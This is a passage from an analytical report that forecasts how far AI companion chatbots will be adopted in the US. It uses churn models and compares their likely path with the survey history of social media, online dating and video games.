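The S shape is also an assumption. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva cite research in which "really new" consumer durables took an average of ten years to take off. They also describe "saddles", in which adoption grows quickly, drops for several years and then recovers. COVID-19 infections in the US followed two logistic steps between March and July 2020, so a single S fitted to the first step would have put the ceiling far too low. Adoption of AI companions could plausibly also rise in two steps if much better models arrived just as use was levelling off.

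### What happens when people quit

In both the logistic curve and the Bass model, growth slows but never reverses. They therefore suit a count of people who have ever bought a television better than a count of daily chatbot users, who can stop at any time.

A simple model of churn starts with two monthly rates. A share a of non-users start using AI companions each month, and a share c of users quit. Use stops changing when the number starting equals the number quitting. If u is the share of people using, that happens when

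a × (1 − u) = c × u, which gives u = a / (a + c)

If 2% of non-users start using a companion each month and 10% of users quit, the share of people using one settles at 2/12, or about 17%. It stays there even after almost everyone has tried one. On average, people use a companion for ten months and then go without for 50 before starting again, so one person in six is using one at any moment.

Ever-use, by contrast, keeps climbing towards 100% long after current use has stopped growing, because each month 2% of the people who have never tried a companion try one. It rises from 70% to 91% between the fifth and tenth years, and a forecaster might report this as a boom even though current use has not changed.

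Some measures of adoption are designed so that they can never fall. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tracks Americans' web browsing, and one of its measures counts a household as an adopter if it has ever used ChatGPT. This is reasonable because a household that disappears from the browsing data may have moved to the phone app. But it means the measure cannot show whether people are losing interest.

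In the model so far, people who quit are as likely to start again as anyone else is to start for the first time. If they never return, the supply of new users eventually runs out and the S-curve becomes a hump. The table compares the two cases, with the same 2% and 10% rates and no users at launch.

| Time since launch | Ever tried | Using now, if quitters can return | Using now, if they never return |
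|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 years | 38% | 16% | 13% |
| 5 years | 70% | 17% | 7% |
| 10 years | 91% | 17% | 2% |

If nobody returns, use peaks at about 14% after 20 months and then fades, because fewer people are left to try the product for the first time. This can happen when people try a product once out of curiosity and have no reason to come back. At the end of the first year, nobody could tell from a poll whether use was a lasting habit or a fad.

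Reality is probably somewhere in between. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, reject the version in which nobody returns, because it predicts that every service will eventually lose all its users, and real services do not behave that way. They mention online banking, where some early customers left disappointed and came back once it was easier to use. People who gave up on a clumsy chatbot in 2023 might likewise try a better one. Users also probably don't all quit at the same rate. If most leave within weeks and a few stay for years, use would peak while curious people were signing up, then fall to a plateau made up mostly of long-term users.

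Libai and colleagues also added quitting to the Bass model and applied it to three American services. Customers gave up mobile phones at a rate of 8% a year, online banking at 16% and cable television at 16.5%. The ordinary Bass model, which ignores quitting, put the potential market for cable at 75 million subscribers, while the version with quitting put it at 145 million. Across the three services, the ordinary model's estimate was on average 30% too low.

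The reason is that m has two meanings once people can quit. It can be the number who might ever try a service, or the lower level at which current use settles. A forecaster of daily use needs the lower number, and an ordinary curve fitted to current users will estimate it reasonably well as long as the quitting rate stays the same. Forecasters go wrong when they confuse the two, for example by treating the number who might ever try a service as the ceiling for daily use.

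The 2% and 10% are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. In the follow-up survey of Character.AI users about a year later, a quarter of those who replied had given up chatbots, which is about 2.3% a month if they quit at a steady rate over twelve months. If 2% of non-users still started each month, use would settle at 46% instead of 17%, close to Facebook's share of daily users. But 2.3% is surely too low for the general public, because the people surveyed were already active users, which excludes anyone who tried the app and left within days. It also includes only people who gave up chatbots altogether, not those who kept using them but no longer for company.

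The level at which use settles depends only on the ratio of the rates at which people start and quit, so halving the quitting rate raises that level as much as doubling the starting rate. Monthly figures on how many new users remain after three, six and twelve months would therefore be more useful for estimating the ceiling than another poll of how many people have tried an AI companion.

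## What the spread of social media does and does not predict

One or two polls are not enough to estimate the maximum share of people who will use AI companions, so forecasters base their estimates on earlier technologies, most often social media. The growth of social media is well documented. Pew began asking Americans about social networking sites in early 2005, when almost nobody used them, and kept asking until long after growth had slowed.

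### The American record since 2005

The share of US adults using at least one social networking site rose from 5% in March 2005 to 11% in August 2006, 27% in December 2008 and 50% in May 2011, according to Pew Research Center. It then rose more slowly, to 69% in 2016 and 72% in 2019, and Pew Research Center (2021) found it unchanged in 2021. Young adults took up social networking years before older adults. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and Young Adults* also shows that more than half of online teenagers already used social networks in 2006.

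| Group and measure | Earliest figure | Reached half | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, any social network | 5%, March 2005 | May 2011 | 69% to 72%, from 2016 |
| Adults aged 18 to 29, any social network | 7%, March 2005 | Between August 2006 and May 2008 | 84% to 90%, from 2013 |
| Online teenagers aged 12 to 17, any social network | 55%, November 2006 | By November 2006 | Still rising in September 2009, at 73% |
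| All adults, Facebook | 54%, August 2012 | By August 2012 | 68% to 71%, from 2016 |
| All adults, Facebook daily | About 41%, 2014 | About 2016 | 48% to 52%, from 2016 |

Most of the figures for daily Facebook use had to be calculated, because Pew usually reported daily visits as a share of Facebook's users rather than of all adults. In 2021, for example, 69% of adults used Facebook and 70% of those users visited daily, so about 48% of adults visited daily. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report the share of adults directly, as 52%. They also warn that Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and paper questionnaires in 2023, so small differences between the older and newer figures mean little.

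The expert panelist who proposed Facebook as the model for AI companions was right that about half of adults used it daily in 2021, but wrong that general use peaked at 72% in 2015. *Mobile Messaging and Social Media* (Duggan, 2015) reported that 72% of *online* adults used Facebook, which was 62% of all adults. Use among online adults rose in every age group the following year, according to MediaPost's *Majority of US Adults Use Facebook* (2016). The highest share of all adults in Pew Research Center's series is 71%, in 2025. The panelist's mistake hardly changes the ceiling on adoption, but it makes a decade-long plateau look like a rise and fall.

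Even the researchers who collected these data called the plateau too early. Duggan wrote in August 2015 that Facebook's growth had "largely plateaued", but within a year the share of adults using it rose from 62% to 68%. In October 2015, Pew Research Center's *Social Media Usage* reported that overall use of social networking had been level since 2013, but it rose another seven points by 2019. A forecaster with ten years of good surveys would still have set the ceiling somewhat too low.

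Facebook reported one billion monthly users in 2012 and three billion in 2023, more than a third of the world's population, even though China blocks the site. These are the company's own counts of monthly accounts, so they are a poor measure of daily use.

### Why social networks spread, and what companions have instead

Network effects are the usual explanation for the spread of social media. Each friend who joins makes a member more likely to visit and post, which gives the friends more reason to visit too, until people who stay away miss photographs and invitations. Users' own reports fit this explanation. In Pew Research Center's *Adults and Social Network Websites*, 89% of adult users in 2008 said they used the sites to stay in touch with friends and 57% to make plans with them, while only 49% used them to make new friends.

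People also visited social networking sites more often as the sites gained members, which is what we would expect if network effects were strong. Madden and Zickuhr (2011), in *65% of online adults use social networking sites*, report the share of internet users who had ever used such a site and the share who had used one "yesterday". The second group was a quarter the size of the first in February 2005 (2% against 8%), just under half its size in May 2008 and two-thirds in May 2011 (43% against 65%). Better products and faster connections probably contributed too, so network effects don't explain the whole increase.

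AI companions lack this feedback. They can start growing without first recruiting a whole school or office, but people who don't use one won't miss invitations as a result. More users give a developer more money and more conversations to learn from, which may improve the product for everyone, but rivals can improve their products too. Frequency of use could still rise as Madden and Zickuhr recorded, but the rise would have to come from better models or deeper attachment.

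Social networks spread from the young to the old through invitations. Facebook encouraged members to search their email contacts for friends and invite those who had not joined, and tagged photographs gave people a reason to look. Amanda Lenhart, a Pew researcher, told Internet News, in *More Adults Jump Into Social Networking*, that an older adult tends to join "as friends and colleagues make the move". The timing is consistent with this. Between April 2009 and May 2011, use doubled from 25% to 51% among internet users aged 50 to 64 and rose from 13% to 33% among those 65 and over, while use among the under-30s had nearly stopped growing. However, older people are slow to adopt most technologies, so the age pattern would look similar without invitations.

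Companions have only ordinary word of mouth. A user can recommend one but gains nothing if the friend signs up, and some users would rather not mention it. Embarrassment is probably not the main obstacle, at least to chatbots in general. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people who don't use chatbots why not. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than one in five mentioned fear of being judged. Invitations are good at overcoming lack of interest. Someone uninterested in social networking might still have joined Facebook to see pictures of a grandchild.

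Smartphones cannot explain most of the early growth of social media. When social networking reached half of American adults in May 2011, only about a third of adults owned a smartphone. Phones probably helped with the later gains and made it easier to check a site many times a day. AI companions arrived when nearly everyone already carried a suitable device. That removes an obstacle, but it also means the spread of phones cannot speed up adoption partway through, as it may have done for social media. A new device might do so. About a third of adults have a smart speaker, but owning one does not show that they want to confide in it.

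Price is a closer match, since Facebook was free to join and many companions have a free version too. But Facebook makes its money from advertising, so heavy users, who see more adverts and cost little extra to serve, are the most profitable. A companion has to compute a new answer to each message, which makes heavy users on a free or flat-rate plan the most expensive to serve. Character.AI cited high costs when it filed for bankruptcy. Falling computing costs would ease the problem, and so would advertising inside the conversation, if users will accept adverts from a companion they confide in.

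The last difference is how hard it is to leave. People who leave a social network usually go where their friends are going. In Pew's 2008 data, only 17% of people who had deleted a profile had quit social networks altogether. Leaving a companion can be hard too. The Imagining the Digital Future Center describes users who would be unhappy to lose their chatbots, and a companion that remembers years of conversation would be hard to replace. But leaving is hard only for as long as the user stays attached to the companion.

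### Companions and social networks at the same age

Comparing the two technologies at the same age requires a start date for each and a question that pollsters asked in roughly the same way about both. The fairest start dates seem to be when a product of each kind was first aimed at a mass American public. Friendster opened widely in early 2003, and Character.AI, the equivalent for AI companions in their current form, did so in September 2022. Pew's February 2026 survey came about three years and five months after Character.AI opened. Social networks reached the same age in August 2006, when Pew also ran a survey.

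Pew asked whether people "ever use" social networks and AI chatbots. In August 2006, 11% of adults used social networks. In February 2026, 4% used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. AI companions are well behind where social networks were in 2006 if we count only companionship, and about level if we count emotional support or advice. The comparison slightly favors companions, because almost a third of adults were still offline in 2006. Among internet users, 16% used social networks.

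Other start dates give quite different answers.

| Start of social networks | Start of AI companions | Age in February 2026 | Adults using social networks at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendster, early 2003 | Character.AI, 2022 | 3 years 5 months | 11% |
| Facebook's launch at Harvard, February 2004 | Character.AI, 2022 | 3 years 5 months | Between 11% and 21% |
| Facebook's opening to the general public, September 2006 | Character.AI, 2022 | 3 years 5 months | About 43% |
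| SixDegrees, an early network, 1997 | Replika, 2017 | 8 to 9 years | Between 5% and 11% |
| Friendster, early 2003 | Replika, 2017 | 8 to 9 years | Between 50% and 53% |

When the starting points are of the same kind, either two pioneers or two products with mass appeal, estimates of AI companion adoption range from well behind social networks to roughly level with them. Measured from the launches of Replika and Friendster, companions were at 4% to 10% after the time it took social networks to reach half the country. That comparison is unfair because Replika ran on much weaker technology for its first five years. Starting from Facebook's public opening is also unfair, because MySpace had already made social networking familiar to millions.

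Emotional use of chatbots is spread much more evenly across age groups than early use of social networks was. In August 2006, 41% of adults under 30 used social networks, against 6% of those aged 30 to 49 and 3% of those aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts emotional use of chatbots at about 20% among adults under 30, which implies between 7% and 8% among all older adults. AI companions have therefore reached a slightly larger share of older adults than social networks had at the same stage, but only half the share of young adults. Use is also lower among teenagers. In late 2006, 55% of those online used social networks, while in Pew's recent survey 16% of teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation. Social networks later grew largely as older people joined the young, so weaker demand among the young suggests a lower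 ceiling for companions, even if older people are easier to persuade this time.

Daily use is harder to compare because Pew asked about use "yesterday", which also counts occasional users who logged on that day. Converted to a share of all adults, Pew's figures for social networks are about 2% in September 2005 and 6% in August 2006. AP-NORC found 6% using AI for companionship daily in July 2025, when companions were older than social networks had been in September 2005 but younger than they had been in August 2006. Companions were ahead of social networks at the same age if AP-NORC's figure is right, and about level if the true figure is nearer 3%.

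Social media use on a typical day rose from 6% of adults in August 2006 to about 33% in May 2011. If AI companions followed the same path from AP-NORC's figure, a third of adults would be using them daily by spring 2030. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does not expect use to reach even 30% until 2040. Experts as a group evidently expect companions to spread more slowly than social media did, and companions' weaker uptake among young adults is a decent reason to expect that.

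Chatbots have spread faster than social networks did. By February 2026, about half of adults used one, a level that social networks took more than eight years to reach. But only one in twelve of those users turned to chatbots for companionship, so Facebook's history may be a better guide to the spread of ChatGPT than to that of AI companions.

### One successful category, many failed products

The examples in Pew's survey questions show how quickly the leading social networks changed. In 2005, interviewers asked about sites "like Friendster or LinkedIn". By August 2006, the examples were MySpace, Facebook and Friendster. By December 2008, Pew had dropped Friendster, which became a gaming site in 2011 and later closed.

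In 2008, half of adult social network users named MySpace as the network they visited most, and 22% named Facebook. A year later, 73% of people with a profile had one on Facebook and 48% had one on MySpace. The 2009 question allowed several answers, so the reversal was probably a little less abrupt than these figures suggest. *Catching up with our kids in social sites* (Collier, 2011) reported that Facebook then reached 92% of users and MySpace fell to 29%. Because social network use was growing overall, MySpace's share of all adults fell only from about 18% to 14% as its share of users fell from 48% to 29%. Somebody watching MySpace's total membership would have been slow to see that it was losing to Facebook.

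Google has failed twice with social networks. Orkut, which opened in 2004, became enormously popular in Brazil but never caught on in the US, and Google closed it in 2014. Google+ launched in 2011 with the backing of one of the world's most visited websites, but Google shut the consumer version in 2019. Meta has done better with Threads, which it promotes through Instagram, but only 8% of US adults used it in 2025. This record is a reason to be less confident in forecasts that rely on Meta or Google putting a companion in front of billions of people. Distribution gets people to try a product, but Google+ shows that they may not keep using it.

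The share of American teenagers who use Facebook fell from 71% to 31% in a decade, according to *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025). Teenagers still use other social media, with about six in ten or more on TikTok and Instagram and 55% on Snapchat. Among adults, Facebook use has held steady, contrary to a 2014 prediction that the platform would collapse as MySpace had.

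Of Friendster, MySpace, Orkut, Google+ and Facebook, only Facebook still has a mass audience, yet 72% of American adults came to use social media. A forecaster of AI companion use therefore doesn't have to pick the winning app. But the category's success was not independent of Facebook's. When 92% of users were on Facebook, the category's adoption curve was largely Facebook's, and nobody knows how far social networking would have spread if Facebook had never expanded beyond universities.

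Whole categories can fail as well. In 2009, Pew also asked about virtual worlds such as Second Life and Habbo Hotel, where people spend time as animated characters. Only 4% of online adults and 8% of online teenagers visited them, despite years of publicity. Blogging had reached 28% of online teenagers in 2006 and fell to half that by 2009, while among online adults it stayed at around 12%. Of the three new ways to socialise online that Pew was tracking, only social networking went on to reach most adults. Three cases are far too few for a reliable base rate, but they are a better reference class than Facebook alone, because Pew chose to measure them before anyone knew which would succeed.

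### How much weight the comparison can bear

The best argument for the comparison is that social networking also looked like a niche when it was this new. In August 2006, only 3% of people aged 50 to 64 and almost nobody over 65 used it, and adults already had telephones and email for keeping up with friends. Nine years later, 51% of the 50-to-64 group and 35% of the over-65s were users. Wanting company is about as widespread as wanting to keep up with friends. AI companions are often free, they run on phones people already own, and half of adults already use software that can act as one. On this view, the 4% who use chatbots for companionship today are no better a guide to peak adoption than the 11% who used social networks in 2006.

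The argument against is that those older adults joined social media because people they knew were already there, which is not a reason to use a companion. Adults who have yet to try chatbots do not seem to be waiting for an opportunity, either. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten of them think they are unlikely to use one in the next year, and only 5% think it highly likely. Stated intentions are a poor guide to what people do with new technology, but people who did not use social media in 2006 had friends who could change their minds.

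Opinion of AI chatbots is also less favourable than opinion of social media was in 2011. When Madden and Zickuhr asked users that year for one word to describe social networking, more than half chose a positive one, most often "good". In a June 2026 Pew survey described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of adults said that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. The results are not strictly comparable, because users described their own experience in 2011 and the whole public judged the effect on other people in 2026. People also constantly criticise social media and still use it, but disapproval probably matters more for AI companions, because people's friends are not urging them to join.

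The argument against seems stronger, mainly because it concerns the mechanism, while the argument for shows only that something small can become large. Social networks did, but blogs and virtual worlds also started small and never grew as large. Facebook's level of daily use, 52% of adults, is better treated as an optimistic scenario than as a central forecast. Matching it would take more people than used a chatbot for any purpose in February 2026, and all of them would have to want a chatbot's company every day.

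## What online dating and video games predict instead

Online dating and video games resemble AI companions in ways that Facebook does not. Dating apps serve people who are missing something, usually a partner, and using one was once a little embarrassing. Video games can occupy someone who is completely alone. Neither comparison supports a forecast that half of adults will use a companion every day.

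### Online dating since 2005

By late 2005, 11% of American internet users, or about 8% of all adults, had visited a dating site (Madden and Lenhart, *Online Dating*, 2006). The share of adults who had ever used a dating site or app was 11% in 2013 and 15% in 2015 (Smith, *15% of American adults have used online dating sites*, 2016). It was 30% in both October 2019 (Anderson, Vogels and Turner, *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating*, 2020) and July 2022 (Pew Research Center, *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field*, 2023). SSRS, a different pollster, put it at 37% in 2024, 39% in 2025 and 37% in January 2026, and breaks the last figure down by age (*The Public and Online Dating 2026*, 2026).

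| Survey | All adults | Youngest adults | Middle-aged adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2005 (internet users only) | 11% | 18% (18–29) | 11% (30–49) | 6% (50–64) |
| Pew, 2013 | 11% | 10% (18–24), 22% (25–34) | 17% (35–44), 8% (45–54) | 6% (55–64) |
| Pew, 2015 | 15% | 27% (18–24), 22% (25–34) | 21% (35–44), 13% (45–54) | 12% (55–64) |
| Pew, 2019 | 30% | 48% (18–29) | 38% (30–49) | 19% (50–64) |
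| Pew, 2022 | 30% | 53% (18–29) | 37% (30–49) | 20% (50–64) |
| SSRS, 2026 | 37% | 51% (18–29) | 53% (30–49) | 20% (50 and over) |

The share of people who had ever used online dating probably did not double between 2015 and 2019. Pew switched from telephone interviews to web questionnaires between those years, and Anderson and colleagues warn that this switch and new question wording affect comparisons with 2013. Some people who would not have mentioned online dating to an interviewer will report it on a web questionnaire.

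The 2005 figure of 8% is also doubtful, because it included visits to any site "where they can meet people online". *Pew: Love is in the air and on the Web* (KSL, 2013) reported that 3% of Americans had used a dating website in 2008, 6% in 2009 and 9% in 2013. The share who had ever used one could hardly have fallen from 8% to 3% in three years, so the 2005 question must have counted people the later one did not.

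Online dating grew in two stages. Madden and Lenhart cite an industry estimate that American spending on dating sites rose from about $40 million in 2001 to $470 million in 2004. Growth then stalled. MediaPost's *Cheap Dates Takes On a New Meaning* describes a January 2006 survey in which 5% of internet users had paid for a dating subscription in the past year, down from 6% the year before. Phone apps restarted growth. Between 2013 and 2015, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who had used a dating app rose from 5% to 22%. An S-curve fitted to paying subscribers in 2006 would have shown online dating close to its ceiling.

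### How couples meet

Online dating looks far more successful in data on couples. In *Disintermediating your friends*, Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) combined a nationally representative 2017 survey of how American couples met with a 2009 survey. They plotted the answers by the year each couple met, which gave them a history covering decades (Institute for Family Studies, 2019). Around 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends as the most common way for heterosexual couples to meet. According to Quartz, 39% of heterosexual couples who got together in 2017 had met online, as had over 60% of same-sex couples.

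Couples who split up before the survey are missing from the data for earlier years. This weakness in the design would distort the trend only if couples who met online were more or less likely to split up than others, and they don't seem to be.

A similar survey could partly make up for the lack of repeated polls on AI companions by asking people when they first talked to an AI for company and when they stopped. The answers would be less reliable, since people remember meeting a spouse better than they remember first opening an app.

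The share of adults who date online is much smaller than 39%. In January 2026, 6% of adults told SSRS that they were currently using a dating site or app. Pew Research Center found that in 2022, 10% of adults with a partner had met that partner on a dating site or app, as had 20% of partnered adults under 30. Many of the others had been together since before dating apps existed. The 39% also covers more than dating sites and apps, because couples meet online in games and chat rooms too.

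A technology can become the usual way of doing something even if very few people use it at any given time. AI companions could plausibly become a normal way to get through a divorce or the first months in a new city, while only a few per cent of people use them daily.

### Why dating has a low ceiling

Most people have no use for a dating app at any given moment. In 2022, 69% of American adults had a partner, and another 18% or so were single but not looking. That left 13% who were single and looking for a relationship or casual dates. If all of them had used an app and nobody else had, current use would have been 13%. The 6% that SSRS found is roughly half of that, which would be an impressive share of the natural market for any product. (The comparison is approximate, because the surveys are more than three years apart and some people on dating apps already have a partner.)

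Use of online dating also varies with marital status. Pew Research Center's *About half of never-married Americans have used an online dating site* (2023) reports that 52% of people who had never married had ever used it, compared with 46% of those living with a partner, 36% of those who were divorced, separated or widowed, and 16% of those who were married. Some of that gap reflects age, since many married people found a spouse before dating sites existed.

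Success also removes users. Half of the people who had ever used a dating site or app told SSRS in 2026 that they had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there. Others presumably gave up or met someone elsewhere. Of everyone who had ever used one:

- 15% were using one at the time of the survey.
- 16% had stopped but had used one within the past year.
- 25% had last used one between one and five years earlier.
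- 44% had last used one more than five years earlier.

Five in six people who have tried online dating are not doing it now. Current use stayed at 6% to 7% of adults between 2024 and 2026. If AI companions followed the same pattern, the share of adults who had tried one could rise from AP-NORC's 16% to 37% without an increase in daily use, which AP-NORC already puts at 6%.

Users of AI companions may not leave the way dating app users do. Someone who finds a partner through a dating app can delete it. People use a companion for the conversation itself, so a good conversation gives them a reason to come back. Dating apps are a closer comparison for people who use a companion as a stopgap and stop when their circumstances improve.

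### Whether approval came before use

Opinion of AI companions is poor, which might keep use low until opinion improves. Online dating can help test this, because Pew repeated some of its questions about it over ten years. The first four rows of the table cover internet users, and the last covers all adults.

| | 2005 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating is a good way to meet people | 44% | 59% | 62% |
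| People who use dating sites are desperate | 29% | 21% | 19% |
| Online dating is easier and more efficient than other ways of meeting people | 33% | – | 48% |
| Have used a dating site | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Know someone who found a long-term partner through online dating | 15% | 29% | 29% |

Approval of online dating came before widespread use. By 2013, 59% of internet users thought it was a good way to meet people, but only 11% had used a dating site. Most of the rise in approval came from people who had never tried it. Among them, approval rose from about 40% of those online in 2005 to 55% of all non-users in 2015, while about 80% of users approved in both years. Growth in the number of users accounts for only about one point of the 18-point rise in overall approval.

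Non-users probably changed their minds about online dating because of people they knew. The share of adults who knew someone with a long-term partner from online dating doubled between 2005 and 2013, while approval rose by 15 points. Neither changed much between 2013 and 2015. Evidence from three surveys is only suggestive, but it makes sense that a friend's wedding would be more persuasive than an advertisement. Approval seems to have risen after a few people had tried online dating but before many had.

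The next jump in use, though, obviously came from the arrival of easy-to-use phone apps rather than from growing approval. Between 2013 and 2015, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who had tried online dating rose from 10% to 27%. Over the same period, the share of all adults who called online daters desperate stayed at 23%, and the share who thought online dating was a good way to meet people rose only from 56% to 59%.

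Michael Rosenfeld told Stanford News (2019) that the stigma of meeting online "seems to have worn off", but that did not make people enthusiastic about online dating. The share of adults who considered dating sites and apps a safe way to meet people fell from 53% in 2019 to 48% in 2022. In the 2022 survey, slightly more people thought online dating had been bad for relationships than thought it had been good, and most thought it had made no difference.

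AI companions start with a worse reputation than online dating had. In 2005, internet users were evenly split on whether online dating was a good way to meet people, and 61% rejected the idea that online daters were desperate. Twice as many Americans now think chatbots hurt lonely people as think they help. The questions differ, but the gap is large. Disapproval of companions may also be harder to overcome, because online dating produced couples whom friends and family could meet, while someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot has no partner to introduce. But a companion is easier to try in private than a dating site, where a colleague might see your profile. Disapproval may therefore discourage people from admitting they use companions more than it discourages them from using one.

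### Video games and the lone player

Video games are older than online dating and social media. American sales of home video games fell by more than 90% between 1983 and 1985, after shops filled with poor games. Nintendo revived the market, and by 1990 its console was in about 30% of American homes. Comparable surveys of individual players began much later.

| Pew survey, by year of publication | Group and measure | Share |
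|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Adults who play on any device | 53% |
| 2008 | Adults who play on a console | About 28% |
| 2008 | Adults who play every day or almost every day | 21% |
| 2015 | Adults who ever play | 49% |
| 2015 | Adults who call themselves gamers | 10% |
| 2018 | Adults who play often or sometimes | 43% |
| 2008 | Teenagers who play | 97% |
| 2015 | Teenagers who play | 72% |
| 2018 | Teenagers who play | 90% |
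| 2024 | Teenagers who play | 85% |

The industry's trade association has reported higher totals in recent years, with roughly 60% to 65% of Americans playing at least an hour a week, but its figures include children. None of these series shows clear growth among adults since 2008. The dip to 72% among teenagers probably reflects how Pew ran that survey more than a change in their behavior, because teenagers did not give up games and then return to them within a decade.

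The number of adults counted as video game players depends more on the definition than on the year. In 2008, counting only console players would have cut the adult total almost in half. In 2015, five times as many adults played games as called themselves gamers. Many of the rest were presumably playing puzzles or cards on a phone or computer and would not have considered it a hobby. Phones brought games to people who would never have bought a console. ChatGPT may be doing the same for AI companionship, by giving people who would never download Replika something to talk to when they feel low.

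Like AI companions, video games can satisfy a person with nobody else involved, which matters a great deal for adoption. A single-player game is just as good if no one else in town owns it, though some games have strong network effects because people want to play what their friends are playing. Games therefore show that a technology can reach about half of adults without friends pulling each other in, but that this can take decades and many of those adults will be occasional users.

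People who finish a game or get bored with it buy another, so a title can lose nearly all its players while the number of people who play games hardly changes. AI companions would fit this pattern if users who tire of one character start again with a new one, which Character.AI's huge choice of characters made easy.

### Virtual pets and simulated people

Some games and toys came close to being companions. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped electronic pet that Bandai launched in Japan in 1996, died if its owner neglected it. Bandai sold about 40 million during the first craze, but demand then collapsed and left the company with a lot of unsold stock. Revivals have since brought total sales to around 100 million.

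Cumulative Tamagotchi sales don't show how many of the pets were still alive after a month. A chart of those sales would look like mass adoption, even though actual use probably rose and fell as a fad does. Nintendogs, a 2005 game about raising puppies on a handheld console, sold nearly 24 million copies, but that figure doesn't show how long people kept playing either.

The Sims, released in 2000, lasted much longer. Players run the lives of simulated people. The series has sold well over 100 million copies, and the fourth game, released in 2014, was still attracting players more than a decade later, helped by regular expansions and, from 2022, a free version. Players can become attached to a household they have built, but they can also abandon it for months or start again with a different family. The Sims is an imperfect precedent for AI companions, though, because its characters do not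 talk to the player.

The reason for discounting these cases is the one a16z gave for discounting old chatbots. A Tamagotchi had a handful of behaviours, which a child could see within days, whereas a current language model can discuss whatever happened to its user that afternoon. This is a good reason to expect more lasting attachment than people had to Tamagotchis, but a weaker reason to infer attachment from downloads, since a product can be far better than a Tamagotchi and still lose most of the people who try it.

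### What each comparison implies

The table applies each history to AI companions. The social media figures are from US data since 2005, and the daily figures are the relevant comparison for a forecast of daily companionship.

| Comparison | Ceiling | Speed | Churn | Light and heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating | 37% of adults have tried it so far, but about 6% use it now, so daily use would be 6% at most | Slow, with a stall before phone apps | High, because success and disappointment both end use | Short spells of use separated by years without any |
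| Video games | About half of adults play, and about a fifth play daily or almost daily | Decades, with a crash in the 1980s | High for each game, low for games in general | Many occasional players and a small committed group |
| Social media | 72% of adults use it, and about half use Facebook daily | About eight years to reach half of adults | Low for social media in general, though people switch between networks | Most users visit daily |

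People do drop parts of social media. Gottfried (2026), in *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*, found that people most often left because they lost interest. But someone can leave a group and stay on the platform that hosts it, so social media as a whole can still have low churn.

Games seem the best of the three comparisons for most companionship use. A companion works for a lone user, and a good conversation doesn't remove the need for another. Two-thirds of the people Rainie and Husser counted as companion users chose entertainment as one of their purposes. If companions turn out like games, a loosely worded poll might eventually find that half of adults use AI for company now and then, a fifth do so nearly every day, and perhaps a tenth consider it an important part of their lives. The median expert forecasts 30% daily use by 2040, well above that fifth.

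But the analogy with games could easily overestimate adoption. Games offer challenge, spectacle and weekly new releases, and people who want company can usually turn to other people. If users want a companion mainly because someone is missing from their lives, online dating is the better guide, and daily use would level off at a few per cent. Social media would become the better guide if companions gained a network effect, for instance if they joined friends' group chats and people without one felt left out.

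### A need of the few or of the many

Which of these ceilings applies depends largely on how many people want artificial company when their lives are going reasonably well. Everyone is single at some point, yet only 6% of adults are on a dating app, so the fact that everyone is lonely at times is not enough to justify the higher ceiling.

Pollsters could publish figures on the use of AI for companionship by marital status and number of close friends. People who had never married were more than three times as likely as married people to have used online dating. A similar gap for AI companions, among people of the same age, would suggest that only a minority needs them. If people with a spouse and plenty of friends used companions almost as much as isolated people did, the potential market would be most of the population.

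Following the same users for several years would be more informative. If they stop talking to an AI when they find a partner or make friends, companions are a stopgap, and the number of users will depend on how many people are lonely at any given time. If they carry on, companions are more like a pastime. It would also help to know the ratio of current users to people who have ever tried a companion. For online dating, it is about one in six. If the ratio for companions stayed near that level as more people tried them, that would suggest a low limit on current use. A rise towards the ratio for social media would suggest that current use could grow much further.

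The best evidence would come from giving a good AI companion for free to a random sample of adults, including people with no interest in one, and checking a year later who was still using it.

There is a little evidence on how many people find company outside their existing circle when technology makes it easy. *Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship* (McClain, 2026) reports that after three decades of forums, games and social networks, a sizeable minority of American adults (24%) have a friend they first met online, including 43% of those under 30 and 8% of those aged 65 and over. This may understate demand for AI companions, since some people will have looked for friends online and failed, and they would not be turned down by a chatbot. It may also overstate demand, because most of the people with online friends have met them in person, which suggests they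 wanted human company.

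## What could speed up or slow down adoption

Phone apps restarted the growth of online dating after it had stalled for years, and something similar could happen with AI companions. Lifelike voices and faces might make them more attractive, memory of past conversations might make them harder to give up, and general chatbots could bring companionship to people who weren't looking for it. Laws and company policies could slow adoption.

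The simple churn model helps sort these forces by whether they affect how many people start or how many quit. If 2% of non-users start each month and 10% of users quit, use settles at about 17%. Doubling the starting rate or halving the quitting rate raises that to 29%. Use gets halfway to the new level in about five months if the starting rate doubles, but in about ten if the quitting rate halves. Other forces may change only how long people talk to their companions.

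In the model, if daily use has already settled at about 3% of adults, the starting rate would have to rise 14-fold relative to the quitting rate to reach the 30% that the median expert expects by 2040. Doubling the starting rate and halving the quitting rate together would bring daily use to only 11%. A smaller change would be enough if use is still climbing, which is quite likely for products this new.

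| Force | What it mainly changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Hours | One large trial, but participants had a daily minimum |
| Video avatars | Unclear, though high costs limit hours | Almost none |
| Memory | Churn, if anything | One large trial, with little effect over four weeks |
| Spread of general chatbots | Speed, and how high the ceiling could go | Good evidence that people use them for company, weak evidence on growth |
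| Friendlier chatbots | Churn, and perhaps the ceiling | One large trial, which measured intentions rather than use |
| Age limits | Speed among teenagers | No measured effect |
| Reminders and warnings | Hours | No measured effect |
| Legal liability | Supply and price, and through them churn | One bankruptcy |

### What a live face adds, and what it costs

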